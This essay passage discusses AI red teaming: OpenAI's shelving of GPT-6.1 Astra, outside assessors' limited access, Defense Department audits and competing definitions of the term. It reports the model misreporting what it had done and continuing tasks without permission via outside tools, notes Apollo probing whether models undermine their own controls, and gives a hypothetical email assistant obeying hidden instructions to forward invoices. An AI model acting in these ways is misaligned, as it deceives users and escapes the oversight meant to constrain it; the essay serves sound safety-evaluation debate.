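OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and called the decision rare for a major AI developer. The testers in the Chinese interviews said managers most resent late findings, but here a late finding stopped the release.

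Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, gives the same two reasons.

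It is not clear that red teaming played any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. Jain referred to poor results on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model keeps to what people want from it. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) also attributes the decision to concerns from internal testing. Testers can measure whether a model misreports its work without playing an attacker, by giving it ordinary tasks and comparing its account with the record. Some of the tests may have used adversarial scenarios, and a company that uses "red teaming" broadly might apply the term to all of them.

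OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is good evidence that internal safety tests can stop a release, and weaker evidence that red teams can. It also suggests that a company's own staff will sometimes recommend against a release. But one shelved model does not show how many findings OpenAI has overruled, and the company set the safety standard itself.

The case also shows why developers have to repeat their tests for each new model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed partly because it overstepped that scope.

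### Assessors inside the companies

If a company does its own testing and decides what to do with the results, the public has to rely on its account of both. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders see more. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports.

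OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. They will check, among other things, whether the tests detect deception, one of the failings that halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many records of earlier tests, but Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing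 but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model that OpenAI shelved before release, as it did GPT-6.1 Astra, would presumably fall under this restriction, so the public might never learn what the assessors found. Transluce can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

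In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a universal jailbreak, because publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a model's tendency to mislead its users, because the company may have no quick fix, and users who knew about the tendency could protect themselves by checking the model's work.

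AI safety researchers almost immediately criticised the programme, telling NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that it fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed it because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the assessors were credible.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) planned for a team of six to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The plan covered training, evaluations and use inside the company. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining on social media that OpenAI had narrowed the scope to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called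 this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so an inconclusive report should at least come with an explanation. A bank's testers have less freedom to speak, but a supervisor can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules, and no supervisor has that power over Apollo's tests.

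The assessors' work therefore does more to establish who receives the results than who must act on them. Transluce's published terms cover access, staffing, disputes and publication, but do not require OpenAI to fix anything. The assessors can still make inaction embarrassing, because OpenAI would find it hard to ignore a public finding that its tests miss deception, especially after it shelved a model because of such tests.

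### Unfixed findings at the Defense Department

Organisations also ignore red teams in computer security, even though the practice is older, contracts are clearer and engineers can usually repair the flaws. In a follow-up audit published in 2020, the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General concluded that parts of the department had not consistently fixed weaknesses found by its cyber red teams, or even entered the unfixed ones in a formal plan.

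A federal website still listed four of the audit's recommendations as open in June 2026. One was for US Southern Command, which runs American military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean. The auditors wanted its commander to rank every unfixed weakness by risk, deal with the most dangerous immediately, and put any that had to wait into an approved plan with deadlines. The other three were for the department to work out how many red teams it needed and how to staff them, set training standards for certifying them, and identify the basic tools they required.

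The command may have repaired its networks without meeting the auditors' other conditions, so an open recommendation does not prove that a weakness remains. But the department had trouble showing that it acted on red-team results, even though it has far more experience of red teaming than any AI company. Earlier military red teams had similar trouble getting their findings acted on, including the young engineers whose missile countermeasures apparently changed little.

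Failure to act on findings is therefore a problem in red teaming in general. A red team creates unwelcome work for people who usually have more authority and a deadline to meet. The Chinese testers' boss wanted the defenders to win. Similarly, the admiral presiding over the Midway war game overruled the umpires when their decisions hurt the Japanese side.

The failure to fix what red teams find is a worse problem in AI, partly because fewer people can check whether fixes were made. The Defense Department's auditors could compare red team reports with later repairs and publish the result, and a bank's supervisor receives a list of remedies. Outsiders can seldom make that comparison for an AI developer, and the new assessors can do so only within the access the company allows.

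A repair to an AI model is also harder to confirm. An auditor can see whether a server has received its security update, but a retrained model may refuse the original jailbreak and still accept a reworded one. A supervisor who wanted AI developers to submit remediation plans, as banks do, would have to ask for different information: how often the attack worked before and after the fix, who measured it, and when they will test it again.

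## Whether the term should be narrowed, restored or kept broad

A developer can choose a better scope, imitate a realistic attacker and fix what its testers find, and still call the work "red teaming". Some critics also object to the name because they think it leads people to trust a model more than the testing justifies. They disagree about whether to narrow the term, restore an older meaning or leave it as it is.

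### The argument from borrowed trust

People who know red teams from computer security may imagine a long covert attack when a company announces that it has red teamed its chatbot. If the company only ran a list of hostile prompts, it benefits from trust that security specialists earned. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, Matteo Dora (2025) writes that the term "borrows credibility from cybersecurity". Dora helped to spread this use of the term by recording an early online course on AI red teaming and building automated tools that his company, Giskard, marketed under that name.

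There is good evidence for the argument's assumption that AI exercises often lack what the security term implies. In the 2025 comparison of published work, no AI paper described the planning stage, when a security team chooses which attacker to imitate. Dora considers the exercise defined in the 2023 White House order closer to a penetration test than to a red team exercise. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people who organised or took part in AI exercises. One of them, Will, said much of the work was "just scanning for normal things" that companies should have checked before release.

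The argument also assumes, on little evidence, that readers take the term in its security sense. Nobody appears to have published a study of what officials, customers or the public understand by "red teamed". CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* warns that researchers and policymakers may mean different things by the term, but offers no measurements. At least one news outlet did take the White House order to mean red teaming in the cybersecurity sense. But few people in AI knew the term before late 2022, and most of the public probably had no earlier meaning in mind. Someone who first saw it in news reports about DEF CON might think it means students trying to provoke chatbots.

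The assumption is most plausible for bank supervisors and corporate buyers, who may have commissioned real red teams. They are also the readers best able to ask a company what it did. The phrase may still impress a customer who has never heard of red teams, but "tested by outside experts" would perhaps impress them just as much.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that shows regulators, buyers and ordinary customers the same product announcement, changing only the description of the testing. They could then ask participants how long they thought the testing had lasted, whom they thought the testers had imitated, and whether they would ask the chatbot about a medical problem. If people trusted a "red teamed" product no more than one "tested by outside experts", there would be little reason to blame the borrowed term.

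Restoring the security meaning would not help people who take any announcement of testing as proof of safety, because a security red team does not certify safety either. Paras, whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, said, "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe." Even readers who understand the security meaning can therefore trust a model too much.

The broad term causes a better documented problem for researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that its "overly broad sense" made their argument about success rates hard to frame, so they focused on jailbreaking, which has clearer limits. Other researchers can also avoid the problem by using a more specific word.

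### Computer security borrowed the term too

The main reply is that computer security has no better claim to the term. It took the term from the armed forces, where the meaning was already broad. In 2003 the Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates and even advisory boards as red teams. Computer security kept the part about playing the enemy and applied it to networks. Dora himself makes this reply, and he thinks the AI version has preserved the core of the idea, which is to think like an adversary to challenge assumptions.

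The Pentagon once used "red team" loosely, which defeats the complaint that AI companies are misusing a term with a fixed meaning. It is a weaker answer to the argument that they are borrowing trust from security testing, because that argument depends on what readers take the term to mean today. A buyer who expects a covert attack and gets a list of prompts is no better off for knowing the history. Computer security also developed rules of engagement and standards for testers, so a careful client could find out what it was buying. AI companies began announcing red-team exercises before they had anything comparable.

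Both sides of the dispute have an interest in how the term is defined. Singh and colleagues describe some of the specialists' complaints as "boundary-work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how members of a profession distinguish their work from similar activities. A security consultant who insists that writing prompts is not red teaming may be right, but is also defending a job title. Companies that sell automated tests benefit from a broad definition because "red teaming" sounds better than "scanning".

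Even organisers of public events have doubted the term. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) report in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* that the closing remarks at the first DEF CON competition included a broad discussion of why the event should not be called red teaming. They add that the confusion extended to method, because the people who disagreed about the name had not agreed on a goal either.

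### A branch of computer security

Anusha Sinha and her colleagues, in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of computer security red teaming. Security teams would add AI specialists, or AI teams would add security specialists. Their best argument is that an AI assistant is a model surrounded by ordinary software, and attackers will target whichever is easier to break.

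Separate teams testing a model and the software around it can each miss a weakness that exists only when the two are combined. For example, an email assistant might obey hidden instructions and forward invoices to a stranger. A team testing only the model might rate its obedience as minor, because a model alone can only produce text, and a team checking only the mail software would see nothing wrong with letting a trusted program forward messages.

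A merger would also let AI testers use existing rules instead of inventing their own. Sinha and her colleagues list duties for both sides. The organisation being tested sets out the scope and the attackers of interest, gives honest testers legal protection and lets them publish after a grace period. The testers keep to the agreed rules and report weaknesses responsibly. Leading AI companies' usage policies often give outside researchers no such legal protection.

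Opponents believe that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres for coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who report them. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. One argument for their view is that flaws in AI models are hard to repair. An expert on AI governance told Singh and colleagues that the analogy with cybersecurity "completely falls flat" on this point, because no update removes a model's flaw for good.

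*From Firewalls to Frontiers* reasonably answers that computer security also has lasting flaws, including Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processor designs, and the insecure system that networks use to share routes for internet traffic. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add further defences to make new ones harder. Unfixable flaws are more common in AI, but security teams have dealt with them before.

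Harm without an attacker is a bigger obstacle to the merger. Sinha and her colleagues acknowledge that traditional security red teams mainly protect the organisation that hires them. A chatbot that gives a grieving user terrible advice may not harm its owner, and no intruder is involved. They sensibly recommend that security teams consult psychologists and sociologists about such harms, but a team that does so is no longer only emulating adversaries. The new branch must either leave these harms to others or broaden its definition again.

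### A part of ordinary software testing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services, favours an even larger category. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the agency, Spring and Bawa define the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They treat it as one part of AI testing, and AI testing as one part of the established engineering work of checking that software is fit for its purpose.

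Spring and Bawa reject three reasons for treating AI as a special case. The first is that AI can injure people, but so can ordinary software. In the 1980s, a software flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The flaw occurred unpredictably, when operations ran in the wrong order, and was hard to reproduce. The second reason is that AI has to cope with situations its designers did not foresee, but so does the software in a car's brakes, which must allow for slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third is that AI is unpredictable, but ordinary programs can be too. Spring and Bawa cite a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, where a tiny change in the input could give an attacker control of the machine.

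If they are right, developers can use methods that engineers have been improving for more than forty years, and companies don't need to run two testing operations. Engineers could work on new tools for AI instead of arguing over whether it needs a separate discipline.

The comparison with brakes also shows a weakness in the proposal. Engineers can decide which conditions to test because they know what brakes are for, but a general chatbot has no single purpose, which makes that decision harder. Singh and colleagues quote the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that "you build once but have to evaluate everywhere".

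Spring and Bawa also overstate how unpredictable ordinary software is. They cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves correctly, and they have done so for some critical software. Nobody has a comparable proof of how a large language model will respond to every request.

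The definition depends on who does the testing, so it would include an outside firm that spent an afternoon running stock prompts but exclude Microsoft's own AI red team, even though that team works out what an attacker might do to a whole product. Requiring outsiders protects independence, which the Defense Science Board also valued, but the definition does not require anyone to think like an adversary.

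### Questioning assumptions from start to finish

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think the practice has become too narrow. They want red teams to question people's assumptions at seven stages of an AI system's life:

- **Inception:** Does the problem need AI at all, and what must the system never do?
- **Design:** How might users game the system or come to rely on it too much?
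- **Data:** Which people and situations are missing from the training data?
- **Development:** Could someone tamper with the outside software that the project uses?
- **Deployment:** What still works if an update fails?
- **Maintenance:** Would anyone notice if the system slowly got worse as the world changed?
- **Retirement:** What happens to the stored data, and to the people who depended on the system?

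The case for red teaming at inception is clearest when testing the finished product could not save the project. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to tell patients whether to come to the emergency department. Testers who attack the finished chatbot can find wrong answers. A red team at inception could ask whether someone with chest pain will sit typing instead of calling an ambulance. No hostile prompt would uncover that problem, because the chatbot might answer every question correctly. Before building the chatbot, the hospital could also choose a telephone line instead without writing off any development costs.

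Majumdar and his colleagues present this as a return to red teaming's original purpose, but by their own account the practice began with war games, so the proposal revives one old meaning and neglects another. This weakens their appeal to history, though the questions are just as useful.

Keeping the red team independent is a more practical difficulty. A team that spends three years helping shape a project may end up defending it, since criticising the result would mean criticising its own advice. The organisation could bring in new people at each stage, but they would know less about the earlier decisions.

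The proposal also broadens the term to cover work that already has other names, such as risk assessment and design review. Majumdar and his colleagues agree with CISA that AI red teaming is a kind of testing, but a team that asks whether to build a system has nothing to test. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI as they hope.

### Whose values, whose labour and whose harm

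In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) focus more on the people involved than on the definition. Testers must rely on somebody's values to call a reply harmful, and AI companies seldom explain whose they used. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to the early days of social media, when platforms relied on their employees' gut feelings to decide which posts to remove. Those employees did not resemble the platforms' users and often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced.

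In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot set off a dispute over values by generating pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Observers traced the pictures to a hidden correction that added diversity terms to users' requests, to address complaints that, for example, every chief executive was shown as a white man. A red team can find such pictures, but it cannot settle how a model should portray people.

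Testers may also suffer from the work. Some have to write as a racist or a sex trafficker would, then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own conscience, and of trauma like that of some social media moderators. They caution organisers against concluding that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. They call for research but report no new study, so their essay does not show how many testers come to harm. Developers can still take simple precautions, such as letting testers refuse a subject.

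Singh and colleagues, writing for the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, want the public to have a say before developers finish a system, but public exercises usually come too late for that. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes an exercise in the autumn of 2024, run alongside a NIST pilot study, that enrolled 457 people from many backgrounds. They tried to make three language models break the rules in three scenarios that NIST's programme had already defined. A student at DEF CON welcomed the chance to change who holds power over AI, but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data".

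Public involvement can widen red teaming to include harms that no attacker causes. In 2022 Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died, relying on an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. Singh and colleagues use the case to propose a test based on a "reasonable expectation of safety", which depends on whether the person expected the system to be safe and whether the public would consider that expectation reasonable.

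The main objection is that these concerns apply to almost any testing, so they cannot settle what red teaming is. A company could pay its testers well, consult the public and still never examine how a thief would attack its product. Public exercises also depend on what participants can do. One person at an event in Tulsa said that introducing beginners to so much at once was like trying to "give caviar to a baby". Few people would want an open contest on making biological weapons. An AI governance expert who had helped organise a public event told Singh and colleagues that the public does not care about design details and just wants protection.

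### Keeping the word and describing the work

Dora would leave the term as it is and ask people to be honest about what they did. He distinguishes two kinds of work that companies sell as red teaming. In the first, software runs a set of adversarial prompts and produces a report. He calls this adversarial evaluation, compares it to a vulnerability scan, and recommends it to everyone as a first step. In the second, which he considers the hard and interesting part, people study a particular system and its users and imagine failures that are not on any checklist.

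A major advantage of this proposal is that a company can adopt it now, without waiting for security specialists, software engineers and social scientists to agree on a definition, which they show little sign of doing. Readers can judge a plain description even if they disagree about the label. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* likewise suggests that more openness from companies could clarify what the term means in practice, or whether it suits AI at all.

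Honesty is easiest for companies with something good to report, though. A company that ran a few hundred prompts overnight has every reason to say "red teamed" and give no details, and Dora proposes nothing to prevent it. A legislature could require companies to describe their testing, but Singh and colleagues warn that requiring them to publish results can lead to easier or less frequent tests. Some organisations have taken machines offline before a penetration test to avoid embarrassment. Requiring companies to disclose only how they tested would probably create less pressure to weaken the tests than also requiring them to disclose the number of failures.

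### "This model was red teamed for six months"

The sentence is invented, but two of the companies that Feffer and Sinha studied reported working with experts for about six months. The sentence omits how many people did the testing and how many hours they worked, so six months could mean fifty specialists working full time or one contractor working a few hours a week. It also omits what the testers attacked, what they found and whether anything changed.

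Suppose the model runs an email assistant. Each proposal would require the developer to add something different. The details in the last column are made up.

| Proposal | What the developer must add | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of computer security | The attacker, the whole system under attack, the rules, and who handles repairs and disclosure | Eight testers posed as thieves who could send email but could not see the model's weights. Under written rules, they attacked the assistant and its mail software, and found four ways to steal invoices. We have closed three and limited the damage from the fourth. |
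| Ordinary software testing | The outside testers, the requirement they checked, and the other tests alongside | An outside firm checked that the assistant always asks before sending a message. It failed to ask in 12 of 4,000 trials. Our engineers tested its reliability separately. |
| Questioning assumptions | What the team challenged at each stage, and what the developer changed | The team began before we built anything. It persuaded us to drop automatic replies to medical messages, and it will review the assistant every year until we retire it. |
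| Values, labour and harms | Who defined harm, who did the testing and on what terms, and how affected people took part | Sixty paid testers, including blind users, helped to define harm before we chose the assistant's features. They could refuse any subject and had free counselling. |
| Honest description | A plain account of the work, including how much of it was automated | For five months, software sent the same 3,000 prompts every night. For one month, two employees tried to break the assistant by hand. |

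The last example is the least impressive, and it shows why a description matters. The developer's original sentence was true, but people spent only one of the six months thinking about how to break the assistant.

The proposals would also differ on whether the developer may use the term. Strict supporters of the security definition would probably call the nightly prompts a scan. CISA's definition would exclude the two employees because they are not a third party. Majumdar and his colleagues would object that six months of testing at the end did not examine the original plan. Only Dora would accept the sentence, provided the explanation came with it.

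The proposals for what developers should disclose are mostly compatible. One page could identify the attacker and the outside firm, list the decisions that changed, and describe the testers' working conditions. It therefore makes sense to keep the broad term in public announcements and insist on this description. That would solve most of the problem of borrowed trust, if it exists, because readers would no longer have to guess what the term meant.

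Contracts and laws need more precision, but they can get it without settling the meaning of "red teaming". The European Union's rules for banks, for example, use the term "threat-led penetration test" and set out the duties of everyone involved. A legislature can set similar duties for AI developers, whatever name it gives the testing.
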